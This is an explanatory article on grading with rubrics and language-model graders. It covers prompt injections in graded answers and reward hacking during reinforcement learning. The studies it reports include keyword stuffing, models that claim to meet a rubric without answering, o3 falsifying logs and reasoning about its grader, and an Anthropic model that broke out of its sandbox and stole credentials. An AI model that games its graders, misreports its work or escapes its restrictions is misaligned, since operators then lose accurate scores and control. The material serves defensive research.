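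Requiring the grader to quote evidence is a better check for a rubric with separate criteria. To mark criterion 2 as met, the grader must quote the words about the angle of sunlight, and ordinary code can confirm that the quotation appears in the answer. The pupil with one weak sentence wrote no such words, so to mark the criterion as met the grader must either invent a quotation, which the code will detect, or quote an irrelevant sentence, which a reviewer or a second model can recognise. This check doesn't work for criteria that require the absence of a fault, because there is nothing to quote.

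Injected instructions cannot change the rules of a check written in code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal a secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code prevented any leak in 15,000 attacks. Grading is harder to protect this way because there is no known secret to search for. Full marks are a valid result, and no string in the reply distinguishes an earned 14/14 from an injected one.

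A second model can judge whether the grader obeyed the right instructions. When Guo and colleagues added such a monitor to the retrained GPT-5 Mini, the share of tasks that people could break fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. But the monitor needs another model call per answer and has to read the same untrusted text. On their fixed tests, several added safeguards gave the retrained model little or no extra protection and made it less capable.

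### A second grader

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* recommends filters for injections that look like commands, and a committee of models for those that work through ordinary-looking content, which a filter would not recognise. A person should review an answer when the graders disagree widely, for example when one awards 14/14 and another 4/14.

The disagreement between the two scores is the useful result, so the operator should not average them. The average of 14/14 and 4/14 is 9/14, or 0.64, which is enough to pass if the pass mark is 0.6.

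How much a second grader adds depends on which model is chosen. Li and colleagues' hand-written injections raised scores for 88% of answers with Gemini 3 Flash and 77% with GPT-5 mini. If those rates apply to the same set of answers, the injections fooled both models on at least 65% of them, and the models' agreement on a high score would be useless as a check. Using graders from different vendors therefore does not guarantee that their errors are independent. The injections raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for only 5% of answers, so pairing it with either model would have exposed most of these attacks.

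If the more resistant grader is too expensive to use on every answer, it can regrade only those that score above the pass mark or well above the pupil's usual level. An injection that doesn't raise the score doesn't need to be caught to protect the grade. This approach saves less money as more pupils pass.

### Human review

A person who opens a flagged answer can usually spot a request for full marks at once, if the screen shows the text exactly as the grader received it. The main drawback is the time this takes. If one answer in 100 contains an attack, the false-alarm rate from Li and colleagues' figures leads to 132 flags per 10,000 answers, or about four and a half hours of work at two minutes per flag. With the 9.4% rate from Liu's ordinary texts, there would be 1,025 flags and 34 hours of work, most of it spent on answers that contain no attack. Reviewers who see about ten false alarms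 for every real attack may start to dismiss flags without reading carefully.

The reviewer must decide what grade to give and, separately, whether the pupil tried to cheat. The grade should reflect the answer without the injected passage. Deleting the passage and grading the rest again also shows whether it affected the score. Neither the guard nor a change in score can settle whether the pupil tried to cheat, because the passage may be a quotation, part of an essay about chatbots, or text that came along with a copied source. The pupil should therefore have a chance to explain it before anyone imposes a penalty.

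An operator who reviews only flagged answers can't learn what the guard misses, so some reviewing time should go to a random sample of answers that passed every check. Even if a sample of 300 contained no attacks, up to about 1% of the answers that passed could plausibly be attacks, which is as high as the attack rate assumed in the calculation above.

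## What happens when the grader's score trains a model

Training on a grader's score makes high-scoring completions more common, whether the text earned the score or the grader gave it by mistake. A model can therefore learn to exploit the grader's mistakes without having to think of the trick first, as a pupil who asks the grader for full marks must. This is how reward hacking begins, with the score rising but no improvement in what the operator wanted to measure.

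### How training finds a grader's errors

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of completions for the same prompt and the grader scores each of them. The procedure then compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{s}$$

$R_j$ is the score of completion $j$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the wording of completion $j$ more likely if $A_j$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

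Suppose a model writes sixteen answers about the seasons, and the rubric has only its three positive criteria, worth 10 points in total. Every answer states that the tilt causes the seasons and that the hemispheres have opposite ones, but none mentions the angle of sunlight (criterion 2), so each deserves 7 points. One answer adds that "the sun feels stronger in summer", and the grader wrongly marks criterion 2 as met. That answer gets 10 points, against an average of about 7.2. Training makes the remark more likely, so it appears in more of the next sixteen answers, and each of those gains the same 3 points. Once every answer contains the remark, it no longer raises any of them above the average, but nothing in the scores trains the model to drop it.

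A grader's random errors help good and bad answers alike and largely cancel out over many comparisons. If the grader makes the same error every time, training can reward the model for triggering it. A highly repeatable grader can therefore be easier to exploit than an erratic one with the same error rate.

All of this can happen even if the model has no information about the grader and no goal of deceiving it. Many training set-ups penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but that penalty slows good changes as well as bad ones.

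### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four times, once for each combination of prompts (medical or science) and training grader (weak or strong), and kept the other settings the same. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the reference panel far more often before training.

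The medical set had 12,519 training prompts and the science set had 19,806, and each prompt had its own rubric. The model went through its prompts five times and wrote 16 completions per prompt each time. For the medical prompts, that comes to about a million graded completions.

Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test prompts per subject. The training grader and the panel scored the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores came from their verdicts. With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. On the medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, and was 0.36 at step 450. With the strong grader, the two scores stayed close.

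To find out how much of the new credit was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. It covers only criteria that the training grader credits at the current test but did not credit at the previous one, and it is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the credit is new at test $t$ and 0 otherwise. $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer about the seasons gains credit for criteria 1 and 2, worth 5 and 3 points, and the whole panel rejects the credit for criterion 2. The exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. If even one panel member accepted that credit, the rate would be zero, so the measure is likely to understate the problem.

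| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The level of these rates is hard to interpret on its own. A grader with many false positives will wrongly give new credits even if the model isn't learning to exploit it, because the model words its answer differently at each test. That may explain much of the 39% and 63% at the start.

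The rise is more informative, but it could have two causes. The model may be finding more of the grader's errors, or it may be running out of criteria that it can learn to genuinely meet. For example, if deserved new credits fell from 61 to 18 between tests and undeserved ones fell only from 39 to 33, the undeserved share would rise from 39% to 65% even though there were slightly fewer errors. Either way, by the end of the weak-grader runs, the panel rejected most of the new credits the grader gave.

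An outside benchmark shows what this did to the medical models. Mahmoud and colleagues tested them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

| Training step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak grader still ended up better than it was before training. But its performance peaked at step 200, and it then lost about a fifth of its gain (a quarter, according to the paper's text). The training score didn't show this decline, since it kept rising almost to the end. The self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues calculate from the model's own probabilities, changed direction midway through training.

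A larger model didn't avoid the problem. With the weak grader and medical prompts, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations and described the mistake in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here apply the groups to the question on the seasons:

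| Mistake | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires the tilt and the angle of sunlight, but the answer gives only the tilt |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "The sun feels stronger in summer" earns credit for the angle of sunlight |
| Accepting a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | "The Earth's rotation on its axis causes the seasons" earns credit for the tilt |

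In most of the first group, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. These made up 32.9% of all cases, even though the graders had instructions to reject a criterion if any part was missing. An operator can't rely on such an instruction, and putting each requirement on its own line is a more direct remedy.

Keyword stuffing belongs mainly in the third group. In 21.1% of all cases, the grader checked only that the answer was on the right topic, not that it made the required claim. The model could benefit from this by writing a fluent paragraph on the topic instead of a bare list of terms.

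The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but each of the three groups made up nearly the same share of the mistakes with both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the task of checking a rubric rather than from one model's particular weaknesses. The similarity could also come partly from the method, since GPT-5.4 described every mistake and was a member of the panel.

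### When the verdicts are right but the rubric is incomplete

A better grader doesn't help if the model raises its score by meeting the rubric while writing worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical run with the strong grader. They asked the three panel models to compare the trained model's answers with those of the original, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

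These were mostly the same prompts. On the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the rubric favoured the trained model and the judges without a rubric favoured the original in 304 cases. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
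| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges in this comparison were instructed to score a response with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which probably influenced the result. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model, whose answers were much shorter. No people compared the answers, so the 78.4% measures the opinion of three language models under one set of instructions.

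The contents of the rubrics offer a likely explanation for the split. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria only 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The next table breaks these down and gives the percentage of criteria, by weight, that the model met before and after training:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
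|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Follows a style | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

Safety warnings improved most, and a model can add the same warning to almost any medical answer. Topic mentions, the purest form of keyword criterion, rose by 23 percentage points, compared with 13 for specific claims. These results fit the idea that training favours whatever is easiest to add, although specific claims may also have risen less because they require knowledge a small model lacks.

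The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. A longer answer has more chances to mention something on the list, and under these rubrics it loses little for being long or partly wrong. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't foresee every fault.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this part of their evidence is correlational. They followed 500 prompts through eight stages of training and compared each prompt only with itself, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no correlation with length. On a subset of 200 prompts, meeting more presence criteria also correlated with making more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20).

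It had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. For a patient who acts on a false claim, the number of false claims may matter more than their share.

These figures don't prove that the rubrics caused the decline. To test that, someone would have to train the same model on the same prompts with more weight on absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this experiment but didn't run it.

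HealthBench doesn't provide such a test, even though its rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, because the model had not trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the overall rating didn't see them. The trained model's rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench conversations, but this smaller fall is more likely due to the different prompts, on which the model's answers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

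Replacing the weak grader with the strong one still reduced the fall in the overall rating, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original when the judges had no rubric.

### Planting a bias to watch hacking begin

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which errors the grader will make, so it is hard to say when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a known error themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the training score as

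$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$R_{\text{clean}}$ is the score from an ordinary rubric grader. Another grader sets $b$ to 1 if the answer has a chosen superficial feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, so the feature added half a point. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the model starts raising its score by adding the feature instead of improving its answers.

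They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench questions, with one planted preference in each run. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average score and the feature appeared in many of the top-scoring answers. Since the exact thresholds are arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations and took the step that came up most often:

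| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking: instruction following | Start of hacking: health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | None | Step 68 |
| Praise for the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular layout | Step 301 | None |

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The two runs that rewarded particular words come closest to keyword stuffing. Early in training, one model began working forms of "empower" into its answers, and the other began ending its answers with variations on "feel free to ask". The onset is less precise for the layout run, where hacking could have started anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the thresholds.

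Wang and colleagues think the timing depends on how closely a feature is associated with good answers. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and checked whether answers with the feature were more or less likely to earn a good clean score. Features associated with good answers spread early, because training reinforces them along with the answers that contain them. Self-praise, which was associated with poor answers, took more than 450 steps to spread. They had only six runs to compare, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

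A keyword rubric lists words that good answers usually contain. If the pattern holds more generally, a model trained on scores from a grader that credits only those words would quickly learn to exploit that flaw.

In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of hacking. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Tricks that are harder to perform therefore spread more slowly, and adding a word is one of the easiest.

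The effect on the model's abilities was less uniform. This table gives results on a separate instruction-following benchmark and on HealthBench, with "–" where no hacking occurred:

| Training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for warm closing phrases | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
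| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | – |

Every hacked model did worse than the model trained on the clean score, but on HealthBench two of the three still did slightly better than the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers, some hacked models showed no loss. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the judge there has some of the planted preferences.

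CHERRL makes hacking easier than usual. The bonus is large, a grader checks every answer for the feature, and only one feature earns the bonus. Real graders have many smaller biases that overlap. The "clean" grader also makes errors, since it is Qwen3.5-27B, the same language model that awards the bonus.

Wang and colleagues knew when hacking started in each run, so they could test whether a monitor could detect it from the training records. The monitors were given the prompts, answers and steps, but not the breakdown of the score. A simple monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and access to the total score didn't help. An agent that compared early answers with late ones and then searched the steps in between detected hacking in all six. Its estimated starting date was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs. In the layout run it was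 82 steps late, but still inside the range of plausible dates.

A closing "feel free to ask" is suspicious only when nearly every answer has it. Since all six runs contained hacking, the comparison can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a run without hacking.

### An accidental case

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that nobody had planned, whereas the researchers in the CHERRL runs knew what to look for. Su's team was training four models with four mixtures of rewards to study when a model should decline to answer. Four of the 16 runs, one for each model, used only factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. This is simpler than grading against a rubric, but the grader's task is similar.

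In one of these four runs, the model, again Qwen3-4B, hardly changed for about 400 steps. Its measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that it hadn't trained on, then jumped from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump.

Su checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training by searching each for the reference answer. GPT-4o had accepted 31.3% of them, but only 6.7% contained the reference. For the original model, GPT-4o accepted 5.3% and 8.0% contained the reference. Su doesn't explain why the acceptance rate in this sample is 31.3% when the training curve had reached about 95%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. A text search can miss a correct paraphrase, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large, since the original model's answers show no such gap.

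Repeating the grading would not have exposed the problem. GPT-4o graded the same answers five times and accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of them each time. Between 95% and 97% of the answers got the same verdict all five times.

The trained model had changed its style. It wrote longer answers with headings, bold type and bullet points, and often included a section called "Key context". On the questions from its training set, 55% of its answers had such a section, compared with at most 13% for the other models. To find out whether the layout was fooling the grader, Su had another model reformat the answers without changing their content and then graded them again:

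| Model | SimpleQA, unchanged | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on factual questions only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Trained on a mixture of tasks | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |

Su concludes that GPT-4o is biased towards structured answers and that the trained model had already made full use of this bias. The bias is plausible, but the experiment is weaker than it looks. The reformatting models contain far more knowledge than Qwen3-4B and may have corrected some answers, even though Su told them not to. Searching the reformatted texts for the reference answers would have settled this, but Su doesn't report doing so. The trained model's score also rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the reformatting, so it can't have already made full use of the bias.

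Su's team replaced the long grading prompt with a few lines that had the grader judge only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and saw no further hacking. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because hacking had occurred in only one of the 12 training runs with the old prompt.

### Reasoning about the grader

The models in these runs could have exploited their graders without any notion of being graded. But some larger models write about grading in their reasoning without being trained to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied versions of the company's o3 model from a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as described.

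In a test called Log Falsification, o3 had to choose between reporting readings above a permitted limit and falsifying them. In its reasoning, it guessed that a language model might judge whether its answer was believable, or that the training environment might check the answer for "certain keywords". This is only one example of the model guessing, and it doesn't show that o3 ever trained against a keyword grader or had learned to exploit one.

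Such speculation about the grader became more common during training, and in Log Falsification this happened without the model's reasoning getting longer. But the rate at which the model successfully hacked its training tasks stayed very low over the same period, so a model can speculate about its grader and still do the task properly.

The finished o3 rarely reasoned this way in Log Falsification. The share of attempts with metagaming fell from 54.9% late in the earlier stage to 2.7% after the rest of its training, and falsification or similar misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about the grader or only stopped writing about it.

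In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour followed, rather than relying on what the model writes. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's.

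They applied this test to several stages of o3's reinforcement learning, again before safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late stages, whether the opposing wishes came from users or from OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more than it had earlier on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty, in two tests including Log Falsification.

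Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model can learn a single trick, such as adding "Key context" to every answer, without any concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. If it came to believe that a grader rewarded certain terms, it would have a reason to use them in situations its training didn't cover, though these experiments didn't test keyword grading.

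### Models that learned to cheat on purpose

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to cheat so they can study the consequences. These experiments can show what hacking may lead to, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. As a check on their method, Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. On one coding style, its gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which had learned to hack less thoroughly, changed far less.

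Taylor and colleagues' School of Reward Hacks (2025) is a dataset for experiments on reward hacking, including in tasks other than programming. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, cite it as evidence that hacking learned in training can lead to broader misbehaviour. They used 400 of its natural-language examples to test whether cheating on code and cheating in prose share features in a model's internal representations.

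Meek and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-27B, which cheated without special training on 27% of a set of programming problems with deliberately faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. They compared the model's internal activity when it decided to cheat and when it declined, and found a direction that separated the two. Pushing the activity away from cheating reduced cheating on the programming problems and, after some adjustment, on the natural-language examples too. Pushing it towards cheating while the model wrote short stories made the characters lie more often. Pushing it away from cheating had a weaker effect on the stories, so the link is only partial, and the study covers a single model.

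In the most drastic experiment, Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 of its own training environments that it knew could be hacked. The model learned to hack them. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

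In its written reasoning, the model expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When a test had no obvious grader and offered no reward for misbehaviour, the model appeared well behaved, and Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Ordinary safety tests could therefore miss the problem. Anthropic thinks the experiment plausibly shows what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking. The model trained on dozens of exploitable environments at once, so the result doesn't show what training against a single lenient rubric grader would do.

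## Making a rubric reward harder to game

A model in training can exploit the grader's errors or the rubric's omissions. Using a stronger grader during training reduces the first problem, and *RubricArmor* looks for omissions in the rubric before training starts. Other remedies change the reward during training or help the operator decide when to stop.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the reward less predictable by leaving out a random part of the rubric each time. With $m_k$ set to 1 if criterion $k$ stays in and to 0 if it drops out, the score becomes

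$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

The method drops some criteria from the reward but always keeps at least three. It drops the same criteria for all answers to a prompt in the same training step, because training compares those answers with one another. The grader still applies the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

The formula assumes positive weights, so criterion 4 on the seasons has to take the form "Does not attribute the seasons to distance", with a weight of +4. A dropout rate of 30% removes one of the four criteria. A rate of 50% would remove two, but the minimum of three allows only one. Take two answers that both meet criteria 1, 3 and 4. One adds that "the sun feels stronger in summer", and the grader wrongly credits it with criterion 2:

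| Criterion left out | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11/14 = 0.79 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| 1 (tilt) | 6/9 = 0.67 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| 2 (angle of sunlight) | 11/11 = 1.00 | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| 3 (hemispheres) | 9/12 = 0.75 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| 4 (distance) | 7/10 = 0.70 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

When dropout removes criterion 2, which happens a quarter of the time, neither the remark nor a correct sentence about the angle of sunlight would earn anything. Dropout therefore doesn't separate deserved from undeserved credit.

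Yang and colleagues' argument for the method concerns noise. Let $f$ be the chance that a criterion drops out, and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average verdict. Dropout multiplies the answer's expected lead over the group by $1-f$, which makes no difference once training has standardised the scores. It also gives that lead a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

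An answer that leads by 10 points on a single criterion has ten times the variance of one that leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. Training progresses more slowly when the signal is noisy, so it should favour broad improvements over tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The tricks that matter most here work on many prompts. In the 600 steps of the main comparison, the model went through its prompts only about 1.3 times, so it would have seen a question about the seasons once or twice. But a tidy opening summary can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt with such a criterion. The rubrics were also much longer than the one on the seasons, averaging nearly 30 criteria.

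GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts or to 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions. Without dropout, the medical score of the largest model peaked at 31.2% under Sonnet around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. These are Sonnet's average scores over steps 400 to 600, in per cent:

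| Model | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The published gains of up to 3% on HealthBench-Hard and 7% on ResearchQA are in percentage points. The HealthBench-Hard gain comes from the 4B model with 50% dropout. Yang and colleagues ran that set-up twice, and the other run scored 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout. They ran nearly every other set-up only once. If identical set-ups can differ by three points, chance could explain all the medical gains. It is less likely to explain the 8B model's gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points on ResearchQA.

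The evidence for the recommended rate of 30% to 50% is similarly weak. In one medical run per rate with the 8B model, the change was +0.6 points at 20%, +1.0 at 30%, +0.4 at 40%, +2.0 at 50% and −0.5 at 60%. A decline at high rates is plausible, because the few remaining criteria may no longer cover what makes an answer good.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with a dropout rate of 50%. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the model without dropout scored 67.5% there, ten points above the later average with dropout. At step 600 with dropout, GPT-4o-mini still credited 34.7% of all criteria when Sonnet did not, compared with 43.4% without dropout.

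Long rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If two criteria both reward the angle of sunlight, a 50% dropout rate removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it removes both half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six published comparisons. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical runs, and in the other pair of runs with that set-up, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

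Random dropout can also remove the criteria that penalize errors. When criterion 4 is dropped, an answer can attribute the seasons to Earth's distance from the Sun without losing points. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting some criteria from dropout but haven't tested this.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Some trained models stop answering the question and instead assure the grader that they have answered it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw this in models trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the grader. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, one model wrote that its answer presented each step, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The grader gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to a differently trained model's answer, which contained the actual formulas.

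Such an answer about the seasons might read, "This response gives a full and accurate account of the angle of sunlight." It names the subject of criterion 2 and makes a claim, but the claim is about the answer rather than the Earth.

Wang and colleagues measured how much credit depended on such claims:

1. A search for certain words and phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers from step 600.
2. Qwen3-32B graded the flagged answers again. New instructions told it to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.
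3. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

| Stage | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| After regrading, before the evidence checks | 0.422 |
| After the evidence checks | 0.404 |

The averages include the 1,014 answers that the search didn't flag, which kept their original scores. The flagged answers therefore lost more than the table shows, an average of about 0.54 from the regrading and 0.57 in total.

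The evidence checks added little, probably because the grader can quote a claim of compliance as evidence. Most of the protection therefore still depends on the language model.

The experiment doesn't show how the new instructions treat honest answers. Strict instructions might lower every score, and Wang and colleagues changed the warning and the quotation requirement together. The average score of their comparison model, which was prepared differently before reinforcement learning, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop offers little reassurance, because the search had flagged just 1.7% of that model's answers, so regrading could have lowered the average by at most 0.017. An operator should first test such instructions on ordinary answers that people have marked.

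A second test did apply evidence-based instructions to every answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and questions held out from training. The gap between the two training methods was much smaller in this test. The scores were 0.682 and 0.735 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.815 and 0.829 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The answers differed from those in the first test, and GPT-4o-mini could remove credit only when it was highly confident that it had found a shortcut. The size of the correction may therefore depend heavily on the grader and its instructions.

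How a model is trained before reinforcement learning also seems to matter. The models that made false claims had first been trained to copy complete answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. The comparison model had been trained by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answer and the larger model, which can see the rubric, supplies target probabilities for each next word. Wang and colleagues suggest that the copied answers contained some claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified.

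Changing the larger model's instructions didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues asked the larger model for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score, but the small model later learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to "discuss the performance implications", and got 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, 42.6% of its answers had at least five bullet points that began with such an instruction. Regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362. In the seasons example, this form of keyword stuffing would be a plan such as "Explain the role of axial tilt. Discuss the angle of sunlight. Compare the hemispheres."

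Wang and colleagues used regrading only to measure the problem. A model trained with the stricter grader as its reward might learn to write sentences that pass as evidence, but this is untested. The stricter grader could at least restore some of the training signal. At step 600, all eight answers to the same prompt had full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric provided no training signal for those groups.

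### Criteria that penalise known tricks

Operators can also add criteria to the rubric that penalize a known trick. When He, Li and colleagues (2025, *AdvancedIF*) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, early versions of the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed". The team then added two criteria to every rubric. One required a clean response without oddities such as a long self-evaluation, and the other required a complete response whose last sentence isn't cut off.

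He and colleagues report that these criteria solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with an example rather than a measured rate. Asked for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, the model trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes. The model trained without them explained after most jokes how they met the requirements, then produced "revised" versions and repeated the whole set. They had also retrained their grader on human verdicts, which they believe helped reduce the problem.

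The scoring rule determines how much such a criterion deters gaming. Suppose the rubric on the seasons gains a fifth criterion, "Contains remarks about its own quality or about meeting requirements", with a weight of −4. If a text consists only of such remarks and the grader credits it with criteria 1 to 3, it scores 14/18 (0.78), which still passes if the pass mark is 0.6. The new criterion also raises the score of a blank page from 4/14 (0.29) to 8/18 (0.44).

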